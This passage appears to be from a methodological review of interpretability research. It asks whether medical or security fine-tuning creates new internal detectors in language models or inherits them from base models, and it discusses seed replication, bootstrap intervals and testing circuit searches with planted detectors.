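UltraMedical gained 3.0 points on identification, which closed about half of its deficit. The fitting reduced the weights of two components, the MLP block of layer 29 and head 27 of layer 30, almost to zero. In Instruct, their weights stayed between 0.27 and 0.39. Keng and Sun conclude that these components already favoured "jargon" and that UltraMedical had amplified this tendency.

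### Whether training only reweighted what was there

The reweighting result has a simpler explanation. If a model answers "jargon" too often, turning down any component that favours "jargon" will help, whether or not that component caused the problem. Subtracting a fixed amount from the logit of "jargon" might have worked as well as fitting 1,056 weights, especially since 563 of the 565 disagreements were in the same direction. Keng and Sun don't report this control or give comparable measurements of how much the two components contributed to "jargon" in each model, which would test directly for amplification.

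Even a larger contribution would not reveal its cause, because the method measures only what each component adds directly to the logits. Suppose that a head in layer 30 adds 1.0 to "jargon" in Instruct and 2.0 in UltraMedical. Training might have changed the head's own weights, or it might have built a new jargon detector in layer 8 that adds nothing directly to the logits but gives the later head a stronger input. In both cases, the method would show an amplified head in layer 30 and nothing new in layer 8.

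Keng and Sun acknowledge that their conclusion covers only direct contributions and doesn't rule out reorganisation along indirect paths. Their ablations include indirect effects, since zeroing a component changes the input to later layers. But they chose the components by direct contribution, so they probably would not have selected a detector in layer 8. Copying the layer-30 head's output from Instruct into UltraMedical, and then only its weights, could show where the change began.

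UltraMedical was also no better than Instruct at either task, so these tasks are weak tests for new medical components, which are most likely to matter where medical training improved the model. The similar rankings on the understanding task still suggest that medical training left the inherited method of choosing a definition mostly intact, but they can't rule out new detectors that help with diagnosis or treatment questions.

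### Heads that also respond to materials science

Keng and Sun also tested whether any of Instruct's components respond to technical language in general. They built a second identification task from materials-science abstracts and looked for components that ranked among the 50 most accurate on both jargon tasks. As a control, they excluded any that were also in the top 50 on ordinary yes/no reading questions. Nine remained. Two random top-50 lists would share only two or three components, so the overlap is probably not due to chance.

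The table shows how accurate the two strongest would be on their own.

| Component | Medical jargon | Materials jargon | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 10 | 56.2% | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| Layer 18, head 26 | 55.3% | 73.5% | 53.9% |
| Full model | 58.8% | 73.9% | 81.6% |

If a head for technical terms exists in Instruct, medical fine-tuning didn't create it, and finding it in UltraMedical would not be evidence of medical specialisation. The evidence for these two heads is only correlational, because Keng and Sun report no test that disables either head on its own. They also don't give the heads' scores in UltraMedical. They disabled one of the other seven components, the MLP block of layer 19, which is also among UltraMedical's five most accurate components on medical jargon. Instruct lost 0.43 points on medical jargon as a result, compared with 0.23 for the most damaging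 of ten random components, but they report no such test on materials jargon. In the materials task, the jargon could be a phrase of several words, while the non-jargon was always a single token. A head that responds to longer terms could therefore do well without detecting jargon. Testing single-word terms matched for length and frequency would address this.

### What kind of training produced UltraMedical

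In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe how they trained the earlier Llama 3 models in the series. They fine-tuned these models on about 410,000 medical instructions, in most cases along with a further 190,000 general ones, using answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. They then used preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same question. About half of the medical instructions were multiple-choice questions. Some included abstracts of medical papers, but these served as material for a question.

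The developers' page for the version that Keng and Sun tested, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, lists the same two kinds of training, instruction fine-tuning and preference training. Neither description mentions next-token training on unlabelled medical text, so UltraMedical, unlike the biomedical and code models that Zhou trained, is not a case of continued pretraining.

It also isn't entirely clear which checkpoint UltraMedical was trained from. The header of another copy of the page, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *UltraMedical*, lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, but the text below it mentions only Llama-3.1-8B. For the earlier Llama 3 versions, Zhang and colleagues refer to "base models" in one place and "instructed models" in another. If UltraMedical started from the plain base model, the two models that Keng and Sun compared were each trained from it separately, and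 some of their differences would come from Meta's instruction tuning.

UltraMedical's training may also explain why it did worse on jargon despite being the better medical model. Tsinghua C3I Lab reports that UltraMedical scores 76.8 on a collection of medical question sets and Instruct scores 71.4. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on exam answers that reason step by step, and tested them the same way. Keng and Sun read off the most probable letter immediately, which may have put UltraMedical at a disadvantage. Searching for new components on the exam questions, where UltraMedical leads by over 5 points, would be a fairer test of what its training built.

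Keng and Sun tried to fine-tune a model themselves, which would have removed most of these uncertainties, but they report that the resulting checkpoints weren't reliable enough to use.

### Vulnerable code in a model without security training

A model can contain apparent domain detectors before any domain adaptation. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) examined how Gemma-2-2b, a general-purpose model with 26 layers, classifies C and C++ functions as having a security flaw or not. They used 472 functions, half of them vulnerable, and did not train the model further.

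They scored each attention head by how differently it attends to the two kinds of code:

$$I_h = (\bar m_{\text{vul}} - \bar m_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{\text{safe}} - \bar H_{\text{vul}})$$

Here $\bar m$ is the head's average maximum attention weight, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of its attention, which is higher when attention is spread over more tokens. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five strongest scores were all negative, from −0.41 to −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads safety detectors and argue that the model classifies code as vulnerable when they detect no safe patterns, such as a check that an index is within bounds.

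Code length could produce the same scores. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly has lower maximum weights and higher entropy on longer functions. If the vulnerable functions were three times as long as the safe ones, such a head would score about −0.55 without detecting anything related to security.

Al Atiiq and colleagues report no control for function length, and their counts of active values suggest that the vulnerable and safe functions differed in length. They found 25,000 to 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. The model's state at a single token has only 2,304 values, so these counts are probably totals across all the tokens in a function. A longer function would then have a higher count whatever it contained.

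To test for causal effects, the team disabled parts of the model and ran it on functions it had originally classified correctly. They replaced the activations of whole layers with their averages over the dataset, and set the outputs of the individual neurons and the head to zero.

| Part disabled | Vulnerable code still recognised | Safe code still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
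| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Layer 0, head 2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The team tested only functions that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. The percentages imply that the test had about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the correct classifications, the model had recognised only 35% of the vulnerable functions but 94% of the safe ones. It usually classified functions as safe, so any disturbance might push borderline cases back to "safe".

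Replacing a whole layer with its average also removes everything that layer computes about the particular function, including its syntax and the meaning of variable names. The team reports results only for the four layers it chose, so the 94-point drop at layer 11 doesn't show that this layer is special. They also inserted the average activation from safe functions into runs on vulnerable ones. This changed fewer than 20% of the answers in layers 0 to 9 and over 45% at layer 14. If layers 6 and 7 held the decisive signal, inserting safe activations there should have changed more answers. The large ablation effects in those layers may therefore be mostly general damage.

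The head in the last row is one of the five supposed safety detectors. If the model classifies code as vulnerable when such heads stay inactive, disabling one should make it classify safe code as vulnerable. With this head disabled, the model still recognised 95.1% of the safe code but missed 38.5% of the vulnerable code. This is the opposite of the expected result, although other safety heads could have compensated on the safe code. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no such test for the two heads they emphasise most, in layers 5 and 7.

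The 20 neurons are the strongest candidates for a detector. The team chose them because they were more active on vulnerable code. Disabling this tiny part of layer 7 caused the model to miss half of the vulnerable functions it had previously recognised. Disabling several random sets of 20 neurons would show how unusual this effect is. Pairing each vulnerable function with a repaired version of about the same length would also help, since the neurons might be responding to length or complexity instead.

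Suppose a developer trains Gemma-2-2b further on security reports, and a researcher finds that the same 20 neurons affect the adapted model's verdicts. The results from the original model would count against the claim that security training created them. The adapted model might have inherited vulnerability detectors or length detectors, and only the matched pairs of functions could distinguish these. Security training might also have turned one into the other, so the researcher would have to run the matched test on both models.

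### Other medical comparisons

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) mapped where several models process information about age, symptoms, diseases and drugs. Two of the models were Gemma3-27B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma-27B. Among other methods, the team removed one layer at a time and patched activations between prompts within each model.

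The two maps are very similar. On six of eight measures, the best layers in the two models were at most two apart. In both models, the best layer was 12 for symptoms and 61 for diseases. Even at those layers, prompts from the same medical category didn't form distinct groups in either model, so the position of the best layer may not mean much. Patching drug doses had its greatest effect at layer 8 in Gemma and layer 0 in MedGemma, with wide error ranges.

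This similarity suggests that medical training didn't move large amounts of processing to other layers. But a layer is too coarse a unit to reveal a new detector, and Marinescu and colleagues didn't exchange activations between the models or establish that one was the other's parent. They also measured Meditron-70B, whose developers did continue pretraining on medical text, but not its parent, Llama 2 70B. They cite other researchers who found circuits in MedLlama-8B that detect patients' symptoms during diagnosis, treatment advice and summarising. That work didn't examine the parent model either, so we can't tell whether medical training created those circuits.

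In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a drug detector. They asked models which of two compounds belongs to a class such as "vasoconstrictor agents", then changed the class so that the other compound became the right answer. OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model, answered 92% of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 90%.

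In both models, patching the residual stream at the name of the drug class restored the original answer in roughly the first ten layers. This is limited evidence about processing because, at the very start of the network, copying the activations for "vasoconstrictor" puts the original word back into the question, so any model that can answer should show the effect. The results for MLP blocks are more informative. Patching a single block did little, but patching about ten early blocks together at the class name had an average maximum effect of 0.76, where 1 is full recovery. The knowledge therefore seems to depend on several blocks, and a search for one responsible component could easily miss it.

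Khwaja and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell opposing drug classes apart. These were almost perfect even on the summed input embeddings, before the first layer. But the prompts for each class always contained that class's name, so the classifiers only had to tell those names apart.

The two models' similar results are consistent with OpenBioLLM-8B inheriting the mechanism from its base model, but they can't establish this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can't be that base model because it came out after OpenBioLLM-8B. Researchers could find out whether biomedical training changed what the early MLP blocks contribute by repeating the experiment with OpenBioLLM-8B's actual starting checkpoint and copying the early MLP outputs from one model into the other.

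## What a single pair of models can support

Keng and Sun asked each of their models nearly 4,500 questions about jargon, but they had only one medical model. With more questions, they could have measured that model more precisely, but they still could not have shown whether medical training has the same effect each time, because a second training run on the same text might produce a different model.

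### Prompts and training runs

Suppose a researcher measures how far medical training changed a detector's patching effect. They use R adapted models, trained from the same base with different seeds, and n new prompts for each. If the training runs differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and the prompts within a run with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, the variance of the average is

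$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{R\,n}$$

Adding prompts reduces only the second term. With invented values of 1 for $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and 3 for $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, one run with 2,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.00. Three runs with 200 prompts each have a standard error of 0.59, with less than a third as many measurements. A researcher with one run cannot estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and would report only the error from the prompts, 0.07.

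Neuroscientists have the same problem when they record many neurons from a few animals. In *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020) simulated 1,000 subjects and split them at random into two groups. The groups did not differ, but all the neurons of one subject shared an offset. A test that treated every neuron as independent should have reported a difference 5% of the time. It reported one 46% of the time with 10 neurons per subject and almost 96% of the time with 3,000.

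The design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the average, explains these rates. It equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between subjects and n is the number of neurons per subject. The simulation's settings imply a ρ of about 0.64. With 10 neurons per subject, the design effect is 6.8, and the true standard error is 2.6 times the one the test assumes.

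Saravanan and colleagues recommend a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the subjects first and then the neurons within each subject. With many subjects, this reduced the false positive rate to about 5%. With one subject per group, it did no better than the test that ignored the clustering, because there were no other subjects to resample. A comparison of one base model with one adapted model has the same limitation, since each model corresponds to a single subject and the prompts correspond to neurons.

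### Which claims need which repetitions

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. For example, "this medical model inherited its drug-name detector" is about an artifact, whereas "medical training builds drug-name detectors" is about a procedure and needs several models to support it.

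| What the researcher repeats | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The detector works on drug names in general, in this model |
| Circuit searches | The circuits of these two models differ |
| Training runs with new seeds | Training this base model on this text reliably has the effect |
| Base models | The effect doesn't depend on one base model's weights |
| Domains | Continued pretraining has such effects outside medicine too |

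A claim about several base models also needs repeated prompts and training runs. Without repeated runs, a difference between two base models could be due only to different random seeds.

Sellam and colleagues measured how much the effect of continued pretraining depends on the base model. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, with different random starting weights and data orders. They continued pretraining each copy on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, to weaken the link between pronouns and occupations. Their bias score was the correlation between a model's pronoun choices for 60 occupations and the actual gender balance of those occupations.

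Before the extra training, the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across copies of BERT. Afterwards it ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. The average fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and a test that paired each adapted model with its own base gave a p-value of 0.001. If a researcher had compared an adapted model with a copy of BERT other than its own base, the bias could have appeared to rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

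The number of test items matters as well. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 copies from scratch on the swapped text, and their average bias score was 0.064 lower than that of the copies with continued pretraining. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both. If a statistical test ignores the choice of items, training more models can make false positives more likely. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) reports that in simulations of brain recordings, tests that ignored the choice of stimuli had false positive rates of up to 60%, and the rate grew with the number of subjects.

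### Three seeds in Zhou's experiment

Zhou's experiment with invented codes is one of the few studies of this kind that repeated the training with different seeds. For each seed, the shift is the interaction in the model that learned the codes minus the interaction in the model that learned from familiar instructions. The last column is calculated from Zhou's values and does not appear in the paper.

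| Base model | Shift for each seed | Mean | Published bootstrap interval | t interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.053, 9.504, 4.134 | 5.56 | 3.07 to 9.47 | −3.0 to 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.094, 3.721, 6.727 | 4.18 | 2.11 to 6.70 | −1.7 to 10.0 |

For Qwen, the standard deviation across seeds is 3.46, and the t distribution's multiplier for three values is 4.30:

$$5.56 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{3.46}{\sqrt{3}} = 5.56 \pm 8.58$$

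Both t intervals include zero, but both published intervals exclude it. The published intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap over seeds and prompts, and they run almost exactly from the lowest seed's result to the highest because there are only three seeds. Each bootstrap sample draws three seeds with replacement, so it has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance of picking the lowest seed all three times, and the same chance for the highest. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval ends near the lowest and highest results, however widely additional seeds would have varied.

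If the shifts of all possible seeds are spread symmetrically around their mean, an interval from the lowest to the highest of three seeds' shifts misses that mean 25% of the time, because all three fall on the same side of it that often. A 95% confidence interval would miss it 5% of the time.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives two reasons why such intervals are too narrow. The bootstrap underestimates the standard error by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.82 for three values. It also does not account for the uncertainty in that standard error, so its multiplier is effectively 1.96 instead of the t interval's 4.30. Together these make the bootstrap interval 37% as wide as the t interval, and the published intervals are 37% as wide for Qwen and 39% for Llama. With five seeds the problem is smaller, but by Hesterberg's figures a nominal 95% interval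 would still miss the true value about 15% of the time.

The t interval has a weakness too, since it assumes that the shifts follow a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check this. It still gives a better sense of how uncertain the size of the effect is after three runs.

The evidence about direction is stronger, because all six shifts are positive. If the runs were independent and each shift was equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of all six having the same sign would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. A t interval over all six runs, which also assumes independence, goes from 2.0 to 7.8. But the runs are not fully independent, since three share each base model and all six used the same task. The three runs from either base model alone give a sign-test p-value of 0.25. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of a positive shift in these two models,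 but weak evidence about any others.

A single run could also have been misleading. In the Llama models that learned the codes, the interaction was −2.45, −2.50 and +2.91 across the three seeds, so a study that trained only one of them would have reported a negative or a positive interaction depending on the seed.

The interaction of 0.283 for the biomedical model that Zhou made by continued pretraining comes from one run. In the Llama models trained on familiar instructions, changing the seed moved the interaction by as much as 2.4 logits. The seed probably matters less for the biomedical model, which changed much less in training, but a single run can't confirm this.

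*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the number of seeds from a pilot experiment. The playbook suggests about 10 seeds for the pilot, followed by a power calculation. In its usual form, for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of Δ at the 5% level, this is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where s is the standard deviation across seeds. Treating Zhou's runs as the pilot, a shift of 2 logits would need about 24 seeds on Qwen and 11 on Llama. Even these numbers may be too low, because three seeds hardly determine s. Under a normal distribution, the 95% interval for Qwen's standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 21.7.

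*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a study of reinforcement learning, likewise warns that small pilot studies lead researchers to train too few models, and it advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 seeds. In *Position* (2024), another reinforcement-learning study, bootstrapped 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time only with more than 100 seeds. Results may vary less across seeds in continued pretraining than in reinforcement learning, but three seeds are too few to bootstrap for either.

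### What one pair can establish

One pair of models is enough to refute a claim about that pair. Medical training did not create a medical model's drug-name detector if the detector already responds to new drug names in the exact base model it was trained from, and patching it there changes the answer far more than patching random neurons does. Repeating the training with other seeds would not add to this conclusion, because the claim is about the history of one model.

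Failing to find a detector in the parent is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a feature for confessing past faults that a dictionary finds only in a fine-tuned model. The original model could still have representations that can steer it towards confession.

Suppose the researcher thinks beforehand that the parent is equally likely to have a drug-name detector or not. Their search would find an existing detector 40% of the time, and would report one that isn't there 1% of the time. If the search finds a detector, the probability that the parent has one rises to

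$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.98$$

If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.99} = 0.38$$

A sensitivity of 40% isn't unusually low. Standard crosscoders found a latent that could steer the trained behaviour in only four of the ten fine-tuned models studied by Kassem and colleagues, although all ten had learned their trained behaviour. With a sensitivity of 95%, finding nothing would lower the probability to 5%. How much a failed search lowers the probability therefore depends on the search's sensitivity, which the researcher can measure.

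### Testing the search with planted detectors

To measure sensitivity, the researcher plants a detector in a copy of the base model and checks whether the search finds it. They could take a neuron that has little effect and set its input weights so that it responds to a group of invented drug names, and its output weights so that it raises the logit of "diabetes". They give other copies random weight changes of the same size that create no detector. A colleague then runs the search without knowing which copies contain the detector.

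The planted detectors should vary in strength. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses this approach to find the smallest change in a model that a monitoring method can detect. Its benchmark makes 58 variants of a model, for example by fine-tuning it for between 1 and 512 steps or by adding more and more noise to its weights. For detectors, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

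| Patching effect of the planted detector | Copies in which the search found it |
|---|---|
| None (random weight change) | 0 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 20 |
| 1.0 | 11 of 20 |
| 2.0 | 19 of 20 |
| 4.5 | 20 of 20 |

If the same search finds nothing in the unedited base model, that model is unlikely to contain a detector with an effect of 2.0 or more, but it could easily contain one with an effect of 0.5. Testing twenty copies also leaves some uncertainty about the search's sensitivity, because even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true sensitivity of 86% at 95% confidence.

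A hand-edited neuron is probably easier to find than one that formed in training, so this test may overestimate the search's sensitivity. Circuit tests have the same problem when they use transformers compiled directly from a known program, because the resulting weights look nothing like those of a trained model. *InterpBench* (2024) instead trains transformers to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests circuit rankings both on partly synthetic models with known computations and on pretrained models, where the only available standard is a circuit that earlier researchers identified.

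The test covers only the kinds of detector that the researcher plants. A search that finds all the detectors that each use a single neuron could still miss one spread over ten neurons, or one that is dormant because its input is missing. The researcher has to plant these kinds too before treating a failed search as evidence that they are absent.

### An affordable replicated design

A modest experiment could use two base models and train each on medical text, legal text and general text, with three seeds for each combination:

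$$2 \text{ base models} \times 3 \text{ kinds of text} \times 3 \text{ seeds} = 18 \text{ training runs}$$

Zhou's experiment with the codes needed 12 runs. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each run would take 33 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and all 18 runs would take about 600 GPU-hours. Zhou's whole research programme used about 2,000 GPU-hours. Runs of 20 billion tokens would raise the total to 12,000 GPU-hours, so a small laboratory would probably have to use smaller models.

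The general-text runs control for further training, and the legal runs control for technical style. The legal runs can also serve as a second test of the effect. The researcher searches all 18 models and both parents for a drug-name detector and a legal detector, such as one for court case names. If medical and legal text each strengthen mainly their own detector, the effect isn't limited to medicine, though two domains are too few to show that it is general.

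The researcher has to run the full search in every model instead of checking the same neuron in each, because a new detector might form in a different place in each run. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of Pythia 14M trained with different seeds had very similar learning curves for resolving ambiguous words, but the layer with the most important heads varied. The researcher should select the strongest candidate on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, because the best of thousands of neurons will look stronger than it is on the prompts used to select it.

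Fixing these choices before training also helps. Zhou at first chose the comparison token separately for the familiar instructions and the codes, and the two tokens matched in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou switched to a shared token before pooling the results, and had to rescore one run.

With three medical and three general-text runs per base model, there are 20 ways to assign the two labels to six runs. If every medical run has a stronger detector than every general-text run, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With two base models, there are 20 × 20 = 400 ways to assign the labels, so if the same happens on both, the p-value is 2/400, or 0.005. The second base model makes a clear result possible with only three seeds, although this p-value applies only to the two base models tested.

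### Results that would support each outcome

For a drug-name detector, the five possible histories predict different results.

| What training did | Base model | Medical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | Detector works | Same inputs, and a patching effect within a margin set in advance |
| Amplified it | Detector works, but weakly | Same inputs and a clearly larger effect |
| Connected it differently | Neuron separates the drugs without affecting the answer, or promotes the answer on other inputs | Path patching finds the missing connection |
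| Made it active after dormancy | Works only when the researcher supplies its input or disables a competing component | Works without help |
| Built it | Search finds nothing, though it finds planted detectors of the same strength | Detector passes the causal tests |

To attribute any of the last four to medical text, the researcher also has to show that the change is absent, or clearly smaller, in the general-text and legal runs.

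The claim that training left the detector unchanged needs a narrow interval. If the margin is 0.5 logits, an interval from −0.2 to 0.3 supports it. Qwen's interval, from −3.0 to 14.1, includes zero but is also compatible with a very large change.

For a detector that training built, the researcher can also count the runs in which it appears. Finding it in all three of three runs doesn't show that training builds it reliably, because a detector built in only 37% of runs would still appear in all three one time in twenty. With six runs, a detector built in 61% of runs would appear in all six equally often. If the detector appears in two of three runs, medical training can build it but doesn't do so reliably, and a study of a single pair could have reported either that training built it or that it didn't.

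Medical training might also activate a dormant detector in one base model but create a new one in the other. Averaging their patching effects would hide this difference, so the researcher should classify each base model separately. Two base models can show that the outcome depends on the starting weights, but not how often each outcome occurs.

It is better to estimate that with more base models and fewer seeds for each. Six medical runs could come from two base models with three seeds each, or from six base models with one seed each. Using six base models gives a more precise average whenever base models differ, which is why Sellam and colleagues' 25 pairs are so informative. But with one run per base model, the researcher can't tell whether two results differ because of the base model or the seed. Pythia's smaller models already exist in nine versions with different seeds, so researchers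 can use these as additional base models without training new ones.
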